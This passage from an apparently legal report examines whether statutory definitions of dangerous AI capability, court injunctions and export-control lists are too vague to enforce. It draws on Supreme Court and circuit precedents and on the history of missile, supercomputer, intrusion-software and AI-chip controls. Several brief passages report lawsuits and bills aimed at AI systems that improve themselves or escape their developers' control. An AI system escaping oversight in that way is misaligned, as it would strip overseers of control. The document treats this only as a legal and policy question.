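In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court considered nearly identical wording in a law that adds prison time for using a gun in a violent crime. To save the law, the government proposed that juries look at what the defendant had actually done. Gorsuch, now writing for the majority, accepted that this would avoid the vagueness problem but concluded that the statute's words did not allow it. He also refused to save a criminal law by reading it to cover more people. Legislators therefore cannot count on courts to repair a vague capability definition. If they want a case to depend on tests of a particular model, they should write that into the statute.

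### Is "capable of causing serious harm" the same mistake?

The sample clause about a model "capable of causing serious harm through cyberattack" has both of the uncertainties found in *Johnson*. It specifies neither the user nor the amount of harm, so a court would have to imagine someone using the model, much as judges imagined the ordinary burglar, and then decide whether the harm was serious enough.

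The government replies that a capability case concerns a real model that both sides can examine and test, whereas the judge in *Johnson* had to assess an abstraction. The Court distinguished applying an imprecise risk standard to real-world facts from applying it to something a judge has imagined, and it said its decision did not threaten the many criminal laws that use terms such as "substantial risk".

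This reply is mostly right, but testing answers only part of the question. Even if a model successfully attacks a simulated network, the court still has to imagine an attacker, a victim and the victim's defences to decide whether the model could cause "serious harm". The more of these details the statute leaves open, the closer the case comes to *Johnson*.

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a child pornography case, the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague if it leaves unclear what fact makes someone guilty, not if that fact is sometimes hard to prove. Two experts might agree that the question is whether a novice with a given budget can complete a given attack, yet get different results. That is a problem of proof. But if they disagree about whether to test with a novice or a professional, the law has not specified what must be proved. Under a statute that named the user, the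 tools, the budget and the required success rate, most disputes would be about proof. The word "serious" would still be somewhat vague, but courts accept that in many other laws.

As written, the sample clause would probably survive a facial challenge in a civil law that applied only to large companies. In a criminal law, there would be a real risk of a court striking it down, especially if the law had no scienter requirement.

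### Can a limit bind someone who cannot measure it in advance?

A developer might object that even a precise definition is unfair because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983). State law made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 percent or more, whether or not the driver was visibly drunk. The defendant argued that drivers could not know when they were breaking the law because nobody can feel the difference between 0.09 and 0.10 percent.

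The court held that the law gave fair notice because the blood-alcohol limit was an exact number. Anyone who has drunk a substantial amount knows that they may be near the limit and can avoid the risk by not driving. The court relied on an older principle that a person who deliberately goes close to a forbidden line takes the risk of crossing it. A precise number also limits arbitrary enforcement, because police officers don't decide what it is.

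*Burg* supports a rule about releasing a model, because a developer that has built a model with strong hacking skills knows the model may be near the limit and can test it or delay its release. The case gives weaker support to a ban on development, such as the one in S. 5493, because a developer could violate the ban during training, before it has a finished model to test. Testing copies saved during training would give some warning, but a sudden gain in ability between two tests could still put a careful company in violation, and the company would then "possess" a prohibited system until it deleted the model.

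The more important difference is that the driver in *Burg* was uncertain only about a fact. The legal limit was 0.10 percent, chemists agreed on what that meant, and a laboratory could measure the driver's blood alcohol afterwards. A developer subject to S. 5493 would know neither its model's exact abilities nor how much ability the law allowed. *Burg* helps the government defend a definition based on a specified test, but gives little support to one that leaves the limit unclear.

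### Three phrases

"Could lead to", in S. 5493, is the phrase in the current laws and bills most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. The bill uses it to define the precursor traits but gives no probability, time limit or required mechanism, and almost any advance in computing "could" lead to superintelligence eventually. A judge in *Johnson* could draw on real burglaries to picture an ordinary one, but nobody has observed a system become superintelligent, so a jury would have only competing forecasts.

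The government's best defence is the reading under which each of the six listed traits qualifies automatically. It is much broader but clearer than the alternative, which is vague because it treats "could lead to" as something prosecutors must prove. A court could adopt the broader reading and judge the six traits separately if the text plainly supported it. If the text were ambiguous, *Davis* would be a serious obstacle, because courts do not choose the broader reading of a criminal law in order to save it.

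"Greatly accelerate" is less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Legal rules often depend on matters of degree, and the Supreme Court accepted as early as 1913 that a person can be punished for misjudging one. The missing baseline is a bigger problem than the word "greatly". Suppose a research project takes 12 months without AI, 6 months with a company's existing model and 5 months with its new one. The new model makes the work 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, but only 1.2 times as fast as with the existing model. The bill's wording, as *Reason* quotes it, does not specify which comparison counts. Congress could fix this by adding a baseline and a number. Without them, a company whose model caused an extreme speed-up would probably lose an as-applied challenge, while one whose model caused a modest speed-up might win.

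S. 5493's recklessness standard does not cure these problems. It protects a person who had no idea that a system might have a prohibited trait, and courts have upheld other technical criminal laws, including those on munitions exports and drug analogues, partly because of their scienter requirements. But a person can be reckless only about something definite. A driver can ignore the risk that a light is red because everyone knows what a red light is. If nobody knows what "could lead to superintelligence" covers, requiring proof that a developer ignored a risk of it does little to fix the vagueness.

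The standard would also poorly separate careful developers from careless ones. Executives across the industry have publicly warned that AI could become uncontrollable, and prosecutors could quote those warnings to show that nearly any developer knew of the risk. Scienter does even less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Court said in *Hoffman Estates* that scienter helps "especially" with notice, and a prosecutor who could charge every leading developer would still choose among them without guidance from the law. The standard would matter most in a case about a clearer trait, such as the ability to hack into computers.

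The phrase "materially contribute" in SB 53 is likely to survive a vagueness challenge. The penalties are civil, and the large companies that must assess "catastrophic risk" can afford lawyers. "Material" is also familiar from other areas of law, such as securities fraud, where it roughly means important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. There will be hard cases, such as a model that saves a terrorist one week on a two-year project, or one that explains a single step the terrorist would otherwise have got wrong. But a developer can comply by assessing the risk and describing the assessment honestly, without having to guess correctly where the line falls. The phrase would be harder to defend if a legislature copied it into a ban on releasing models.

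### What courts have said about AI laws

In *X.AI v. Bonta*, a federal judge considered a vagueness challenge to an AI statute. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning.

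Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was unclear on its own, but the law followed it with a list of twelve required topics. When xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, he answered that Ninth Circuit precedent does not require a list of factors at all, so an incomplete one is probably sufficient. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", but it had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that the industry found it ambiguous. Bernal declined to decide whether the law covered systems that xAI licensed from others, because this was an as-applied challenge and xAI had not alleged that it had any.

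The ruling suggests that a list of examples and established industry terms will help a state defend a capability definition. Its value as a precedent is limited, though, because it is a trial judge's prediction on a thin record, and Bernal said that later evidence might change the result. AB 2013 also requires companies to disclose facts about their own past conduct, which they already know. It is much harder to determine what a model could help a stranger do. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reported in June that the case was continuing. AB 2013 remained in force during the appeal.

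xAI filed a second suit in April 2026 against Colorado's SB 24-205, which requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the law does not adequately define either term, or "historical discrimination". It adds that the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, also has the power to write the rules that give these words meaning, and that this invites arbitrary enforcement. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), vagueness is one of four constitutional claims, alongside free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection. A working group had already proposed an amendment to the law in March, before xAI sued.

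xAI's vagueness claim has a weakness that any developer's claim might share. To show that it had a right to sue, xAI stated that its chatbot Grok "is" a high-risk system as the law defines one, then argued that the definition was too vague to understand. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company that a term clearly covers cannot complain that the term is vague as applied to others. xAI can answer that it knows it is covered but not what it must prevent, so "algorithmic discrimination" is its better target. A developer challenging a capability definition could be in a more awkward position, because admitting that its model is probably covered means admitting that the model is probably dangerous.

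xAI's complaint about the attorney general's rulemaking power may not succeed either. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court treated the village's power to issue clarifying regulations as a reason to uphold the ordinance. The complaint would be stronger if an official had used the power to target one company, but xAI sued before the law took effect and could not show that.

### Why speech claims raise the bar

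A law that restricts speech faces a stricter vagueness test, because people who are unsure what they may say tend to say less than the law allows. It must also pass a separate First Amendment review. AI companies therefore have good reason to argue that capability laws restrict speech.

The argument is easiest to make against disclosure rules, because they require a company to say something. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three standards of review. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", most of which survive.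 Bernal used intermediate scrutiny for AB 2013 and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

Statements about dangerous capabilities may not qualify as uncontroversial. Courts have blocked required warnings about the cancer risks of acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risks. Experts disagree at least as much about how far AI models help people make biological weapons. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children, because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content.

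SB 53 is easier to defend than those laws because developers publish their own safety frameworks rather than repeat a government warning. In a 2024 social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing content policies. The risk assessments are more open to challenge because the state chose the categories and companies have to judge how dangerous their own products are. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, and that a broad ruling in its favour could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, expects the state to win.

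Limits on research raise the harder problem of prior restraint, a government order or licensing system that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that if the government classified AI research and barred scientists from publishing it, courts would presume the restriction unconstitutional unless publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A requirement to get approval before releasing a model would be an administrative prior restraint, which they think courts would probably permit. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

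There is little case law. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that he needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel later agreed as to source code, which people can read. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the case set no binding precedent. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A judge might well treat instructions for a weapon the same way, but it would be harder to show that a paper on faster training methods threatened immediate harm.

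S. 5493 mostly restricts building and possessing systems, which a court might treat as conduct rather than speech. But the line is unclear for a researcher who writes and shares code that helps AI improve itself, and the bill's charter system would make some development depend on official permission. When a licensing system covers speech, the Supreme Court requires "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide the officials who run it. The phrase "could lead to" would fail that test. A limit based on compute would be much more likely to pass, because officials would have almost no discretion in applying it.

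### Court orders must be definite too

A judge who orders a company to stop doing something must be specific, because anyone who disobeys can be held in contempt and fined or jailed. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65 requires an injunction to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail. A plaintiff can sometimes avoid a statute's vagueness problems by suing under an old, general law, but the judge faces the same problems when writing the order.

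In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out a Federal Trade Commission order as too vague to enforce. LabMD was a medical laboratory whose billing manager had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing the personal information of about 9,300 people. The commission ordered the company to create a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court assumed that LabMD had acted unlawfully but found that the order did not tell the company to stop any particular act.

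The court explained the problem by imagining a contempt hearing. The commission's expert testifies that a reasonable program would include a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert testifies that it would not. The order never mentioned that safeguard, so the judge cannot find the company in contempt without in effect writing a new order after the fact. An order requiring a developer to prevent "dangerous capabilities" would lead to the same kind of dispute, with experts disagreeing about prompts and token budgets.

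A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 raises this question. Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), allege that the companies have created a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, the development of superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

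*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the order the nonprofits want. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems "more capable" than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026, and would bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at building more capable AI.

The fixed date is an advantage because each company would compare a new system with one it already has. But a new model might be better at mathematics and worse at chemistry, and the order would need a rule for combining the two. It would also need to specify whether the baseline includes models that a company was using internally but had not released. Even an old model could become "more capable" if the company gave it a larger token budget. The ban on AI-directed research would require a judge to decide how much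 human involvement makes the research no longer autonomous. The suit's factual claims may be strong, but the order would be difficult to enforce without a specified set of tests.

*LabMD* does not bind California's state courts, which have sometimes accepted loosely worded nuisance injunctions. In 1997 the California Supreme Court upheld an order that barred gang members in San Jose from "annoying" certain residents, partly because the context made the meaning clear enough. That order dealt with familiar conduct in a four-block neighbourhood, whereas a judge would have far less context for deciding which of two AI models is more capable.

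Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the motion was still pending. A judge could enforce that order fairly easily if it named the overseer and defined "new model", because nobody would have to measure capability. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values". OpenAI could not know in advance what evidence would satisfy that condition, and a contempt hearing would probably become the contest between experts that the Eleventh Circuit described.

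## What do export control lists teach?

US prosecutors have enforced legal definitions of dangerous technology for decades through export controls. Anyone who wilfully exports a controlled item without a licence can get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that S. 5493 proposes. Exporters have therefore had good reason to dispute what the definitions mean, and some of those disputes have reached juries and appeal courts.

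### How the two lists work

The State Department maintains the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which covers "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Listing an item usually means that an exporter needs a licence, not that the export is illegal. For Commerce items, whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination and the buyer.

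Each Commerce entry has a five-character code. In 3A001, the 3 means electronics, the A means equipment or components, and the last three digits identify the entry. Most entries set limits that an engineer can measure. One part of 3A001 covers chips rated to work across the whole range from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, a range that a missile may need but a phone does not. An exporter can read the rating off the manufacturer's data sheet and look up the destination on a chart.

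The Munitions List has relied more on describing what an item is for. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook explained why officials do not name every product. They would miss some, just as they would if they tried to list every bicycle by manufacturer and model, and a company could replace a listed Mark 4 with an unlisted Mark 5. A list of named AI models would go out of date even faster, because developers release new versions every few months.

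A company unsure which export control list covers its product can ask the government. The State Department answers a "commodity jurisdiction" request after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments, and Commerce classifies items for its own list. A similar procedure would let an AI developer get an official answer before releasing a model. That answer would not stay reliable as long as one about a chip, because users could later give the model tools that officials had not tested it with.

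### Range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that seven governments announced in 1987, contains one of the clearest capability definitions in export control. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much, and 300 km because that distance would matter even in a small theatre of war. Member governments write the test into their own control lists.

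A rocket with a lighter payload flies further, so a seller could stay under the limit by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a short range. The regime therefore requires governments to consider how far the missile would go with a different payload. They can estimate this from its design. A rocket gains a speed of *v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *u* is its exhaust speed, *m*₀ is its launch mass and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel has burned. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn, its greatest range is about *v*²/*g*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

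A missile with 2,000 kg of fuel, an empty weight of 1,000 kg and an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second can carry a 1,000 kg payload 237 km. Its mass halves during the burn, and it reaches about 1,525 metres per second. With a 500 kg payload, it reaches about 1,864 metres per second and flies 354 km. The regime's strictest category covers this missile even if the manufacturer advertises only the heavier payload.

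The United States and China had this dispute over the M-11, a missile that China advertised with a range of about 280 km and a payload of 800 kg. American officials argued that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. In a joint statement of October 1994, China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent" capability.

The regime also sets the conditions for calculating range. Governments must assume full fuel tanks, the trajectory that maximizes range, a standard atmosphere and no wind. They must disregard operating restrictions and the limits of the missile's data links. In AI terms, the regime specifies how to elicit the capability and ignores safeguards. A capability definition for AI could copy both features, but it would have no equivalent of the rocket equation. Nobody can derive from a model's size or training compute whether it can break into a particular kind of network,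 so someone has to test it. The help a person gets from a model also depends heavily on what that person already knows, whereas a missile's range doesn't depend on the buyer's abilities.

Even a definition this precise can cover the wrong things. Large surveillance and attack drones can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so the regime put them in the same category as ballistic missiles, with a strong presumption that governments would refuse to export them. The United States wanted to sell such drones, and in July 2020 it announced it would treat those with a top speed below 800 km per hour more leniently.

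### The supercomputer limits

In the early 1990s, US export rules treated a computer as a supercomputer if it reached 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). Officials calculated the rating from the machine's design. In October 1995 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers and set limits for each. The table shows the limits for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell those countries a computer above the limit.

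| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 11 months. Congress had slowed the process in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and by making the president wait 180 days before raising that figure. Ordinary computers soon reached it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon.

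Both the threshold and its unit of measurement failed. A buyer could link many cheap computers into a cluster far more powerful than any single machine the rules covered, and the MTOPS formula was a poor guide to how newer processors performed on scientific work. In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The first limit was 0.75, and BIS later raised it in steps to 70.

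The MTOPS limits went out of date by covering more and more machines that posed no special danger. A training compute threshold can have the same problem as cheaper chips bring more companies above it, and it can also miss dangerous models as better algorithms let them stay below it.

BIS now uses similar numerical thresholds for AI chips, and has had to keep changing them. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), entry 3A090.a covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, a score that combines the chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The entry also covers chips that score at least 1,600 if their "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area, is 5.92 or more.

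The first version, from October 2022, combined the 4,800 score with a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with performance density, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who stays under a compute threshold gets a weaker model. That argument does not fully apply to chips, because the H800 reduced the connection speed that BIS measured but kept most of the useful performance.

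Officials can also change a definition's effect without rewording it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A product can stay on the control list while a licence that was nearly impossible to get becomes obtainable.

### "Specially designed"

Many control list entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item. Until 2013 the Commerce rules had no general definition of the phrase, and exporters disagreed about whether it meant parts that only worked with the controlled item or any part designed with it in mind. In one case, two men had shipped a control panel to India for a hot isostatic press, a machine that can make missile parts. The trial judge acquitted them because he thought the phrase was unconstitutionally vague, but in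 2004 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not.

The State and Commerce Departments adopted a common definition that took effect in October 2013. It has two steps, which lawyers call "catch and release". The first step catches an item in either of two ways:

- its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance that the control list entry describes
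- it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item.

The second limb is so broad that on its own it would cover every screw in a fighter jet. The second step therefore releases parts and software that meet any one of six exclusions. One exclusion covers screws, washers, springs, wire and similar hardware, whatever their shape. Another covers parts that an official classification has already cleared. A third covers parts with the same function and performance, and equivalent form and fit, as a part in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production. This third exclusion releases a pump for a military aircraft if essentially the same pump is used in an ordinary airliner.

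The other three exclusions depend on what the developer knew. They release a part if the developer made it for general use, for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or only for uncontrolled ones. To use the exclusions for general or mixed use, an exporter must support the claim with documents from the time of development. These documents give a court better evidence than an engineer's recollection ten years later, and the requirement rewards companies that keep records.

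The catch-and-release structure would help drafters of an AI law because it allows broad wording without covering obviously harmless products. But its exclusions would not work for AI. Developers make nearly every leading AI model for general use and can easily document this, so an exclusion for general-purpose products would release the models the law was meant to cover.

### "Intrusion software"

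The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added an entry on "intrusion software" in December 2013. Its members wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

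The second of these describes what most software exploits do. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and companies hire testers to use them against their own networks. Wassenaar controlled systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A researcher in Texas who emailed the details of a flaw to the affected company in Germany might have been exporting controlled technology.

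BIS proposed to adopt the entry in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Security companies explained that they shared this kind of information across borders every day, often within hours of an attack. BIS shelved the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

The members made three main changes in December 2017. They replaced "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", which is closer to what a person running an attack does. They excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and defined both terms. They also excluded software limited to installing updates with the permission of the system's owner.

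BIS published its own rule in October 2021, effective March 2022. The rule included a licence exception for most cybersecurity exports, but withheld it when the exporter knew or had reason to know that someone would use the item to attack a system without its owner's permission. The rule also withheld the exception from exports to many government buyers in countries of concern.

The 2013 definition was precise compared with the AI bills, and a programmer could usually tell whether code met it. It failed because it described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. A definition covering AI models that can find and exploit software flaws would have the same problem. Wassenaar's solution was to add facts about who was using the software and why. That works for a sale to a known customer, but like Connecticut's authorization element, it is little help in classifying a model beforehand.

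### Phase shifters and a late official answer

Courts examined these lists in most detail in the case of Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei, whose company bought electronic parts in the United States and shipped them to China. A jury convicted them on two counts of exporting phase shifters, chips that adjust the timing of radio waves, without a State Department licence. The relevant Munitions List category covered components "specifically designed or modified for use with" certain military electronics, except those "in normal commercial use".

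The defendants argued that the category was too vague for an ordinary person to understand. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), Chief Judge Sandra Lynch, writing for the First Circuit, rejected the argument as applied to them. The category required the jury to decide three factual questions: whether the phase shifters were designed for military use, whether they were used with the listed equipment, and whether they had normal commercial uses. Experts had testified for both sides, and the evidence might support more than one answer, but what the government had to prove was clear.

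Lynch also relied on facts about the defendants, who ran a multimillion-dollar business, pursued military customers, and had received written warnings from suppliers that the parts were subject to State Department control. They could have asked for an official classification, and the statute punished only wilful violations. Much of this would apply to a frontier AI developer, which has lawyers and knows that its products are sensitive. But the ruling depended first on the three questions, and a phrase like "could lead to superintelligence" provides nothing comparable.

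The appeals court still vacated the convictions on those two counts. In 2002 the Commerce Department had classified the phase shifters as dual-use items on its own list. In 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer, but not the public, that they belonged under State Department control. Wu and Wei exported them in June 2006. The State Department did not rule on the first model until December 2007. It never formally ruled on the second, though it certified to the court before trial that the State Department's list covered it. The trial judge instructed the jury not to question the department's determinations.

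This instruction took an element of the crime away from the jury. Lynch held that the government may not decide after the fact that a defendant's conduct violated the law. The jury had to decide whether the list covered the chips in June 2006. In her view, disagreement among officials did not make the list vague, just as a legal limit on the length of a shotgun barrel does not become vague when two police officers measure the same barrel differently.

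Lynch contrasted the case with two earlier ones in which juries had to accept a government designation. In both, officials had made the designation before the defendant acted, so the jury only had to decide whether it existed. Similarly, if an agency had designated an AI model as dangerous before a company released it, the designation could probably bind a jury. If the agency tested the model after release and then announced that the law had covered it all along, the company would be entitled to have the jury decide whether the law covered the model.

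Wu and Wei had also exported electronic converters on the Commerce Control List, and the judge had given the jury much the same faulty instruction about those. Lynch upheld these convictions because the error made no difference. The converters were rated for −55 to 125 degrees, the list already covered converters with that rating, and the defendants disputed neither point. Twelve of Wu's convictions stood because the list set a measurable limit. A compute threshold would probably work as the temperature rating did, while a term like "expert-level assistance" would lead to the kind of dispute the phase shifters caused.

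The State Department was already drafting a more specific version of the category when Lynch wrote. The draft named phase shifters, so that prosecutors would no longer have to prove in every case that the list covered them.

### The riflescope nobody would explain

Four years before *Wu*, the federal appeals court in Chicago considered a designation whose basis the government kept secret. Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". At trial, an official testified that his office had found that the Leupold model met this description, but he would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them, and the prosecution did not produce the office's decision.

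The trial judge in the Western District of Wisconsin (2008) thought this was enough. She had ruled before trial that the reasons for listing an article were as irrelevant as the reasons for banning cocaine would be in a drug dealer's trial. Easterbrook answered that the prosecution in a cocaine case must prove that the powder is cocaine and not sugar, so in this case it had to prove that the scope met military specifications. He compared keeping a designation unpublished in a desk drawer until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian governments.

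Pulungan won on a narrower ground, so Easterbrook's criticism of the secret designation did not decide the case. The government conceded that it had to show he knew he needed a licence, but its evidence showed only that he believed Indonesia was under an arms embargo, which had ended two years earlier. He had lied about the destination to evade that embargo.

Secrecy would be a greater problem in an AI case. To prove that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the government might have to show the jury the questions, the model's answers and an expert's explanation of which answers were correct. Easterbrook pointed to a middle course that neither side had tried, the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges manage secret evidence in criminal trials. He also suggested that the regulation could keep its general description and add the products that officials had already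 tested, so that exporters would know about those products and the general wording would still cover the rest.

### Designations that courts cannot review

Easterbrook's suggestion would also have made the designation immune from challenge. Under 22 U.S.C. 2778(h), courts cannot review the designation of items as defence articles "in regulations issued under this section". If the regulation had named the Leupold scope, Pulungan could have argued that his scopes were a different model, but not that the State Department was wrong to include it. The department instead put its decision in a letter to the manufacturer, and Easterbrook held that the statute did not protect it. A federal trial court in Washington had read the provision more broadly in 1996. Lynch left open how broadly to read it, and whether "judicial review" includes a decision by a jury.

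Commerce's export control functions are instead exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them (50 U.S.C. 4821(a)). BIS therefore doesn't have to invite public comments before changing a rule. In November 2026, it relied on this provision to keep an ownership rule on hold for another two months (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The provision also blocks the ordinary lawsuit in which a company argues that an agency's classification was arbitrary.

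Neither statute removes a defendant's constitutional rights, and a prosecutor must still prove each element of a crime to a jury. Congress could similarly bar developers from challenging an AI agency's published list of dangerous models in court. This would avoid long disputes between experts, and naming a model in the regulation would leave little doubt that it is covered. But a developer would have no ordinary remedy against a mistaken evaluation. Courts have accepted that arrangement for weapons, which involve foreign policy and often have a plain military purpose. It would be harder to defend for a general-purpose product whose danger depends on contested tests.

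### The control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS added AI model weights, a model's trained parameters, to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips and models.

BIS justified the control by what models might be able to do, including helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and supporting powerful cyberattacks, but it set the threshold in training compute. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control excluded closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded all open-weight models. BIS placed no new restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

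The text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in part, dealt with fine-tuning more directly than California's SB 53. Its rules on weights produced abroad covered models that someone had further trained or compressed. Data centres with a special authorisation could fine-tune a controlled model using no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance was 5 × 10²⁵.

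Because the rule exempted open-weight models, a company would have needed a licence, or an exception from the licence requirement, to send a controlled model's weights to one customer abroad, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing them to everyone. BIS said that the exemption followed its general practice and kept the rule focused on the starkest risks. Export law has long treated published technology leniently, partly to protect free speech. That leniency fits poorly with a rule about dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

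Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told his enforcement officials not to enforce it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office whether the press release announcing the withdrawal was itself a "rule" under federal law. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS still had not removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. For 18 months, exporters could read a capability-related control in the official regulations and know only from announcements that nobody would apply it.

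BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and stated that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed entry 4E091. No court ever had to interpret the entry.

The successor rule controls access to computing power instead of weights. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12,000,000, equal to 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, so a provider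 cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. The control does not cover Chinese companies that rent computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

The stated aim is still to stop these companies from training advanced models that could help with weapons or cyber-espionage. A court applying the rule would have to add up chips, trace a customer's ownership and decide what the exporter knew, but would not have to decide what any model can do.

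## What do select agent rules teach?

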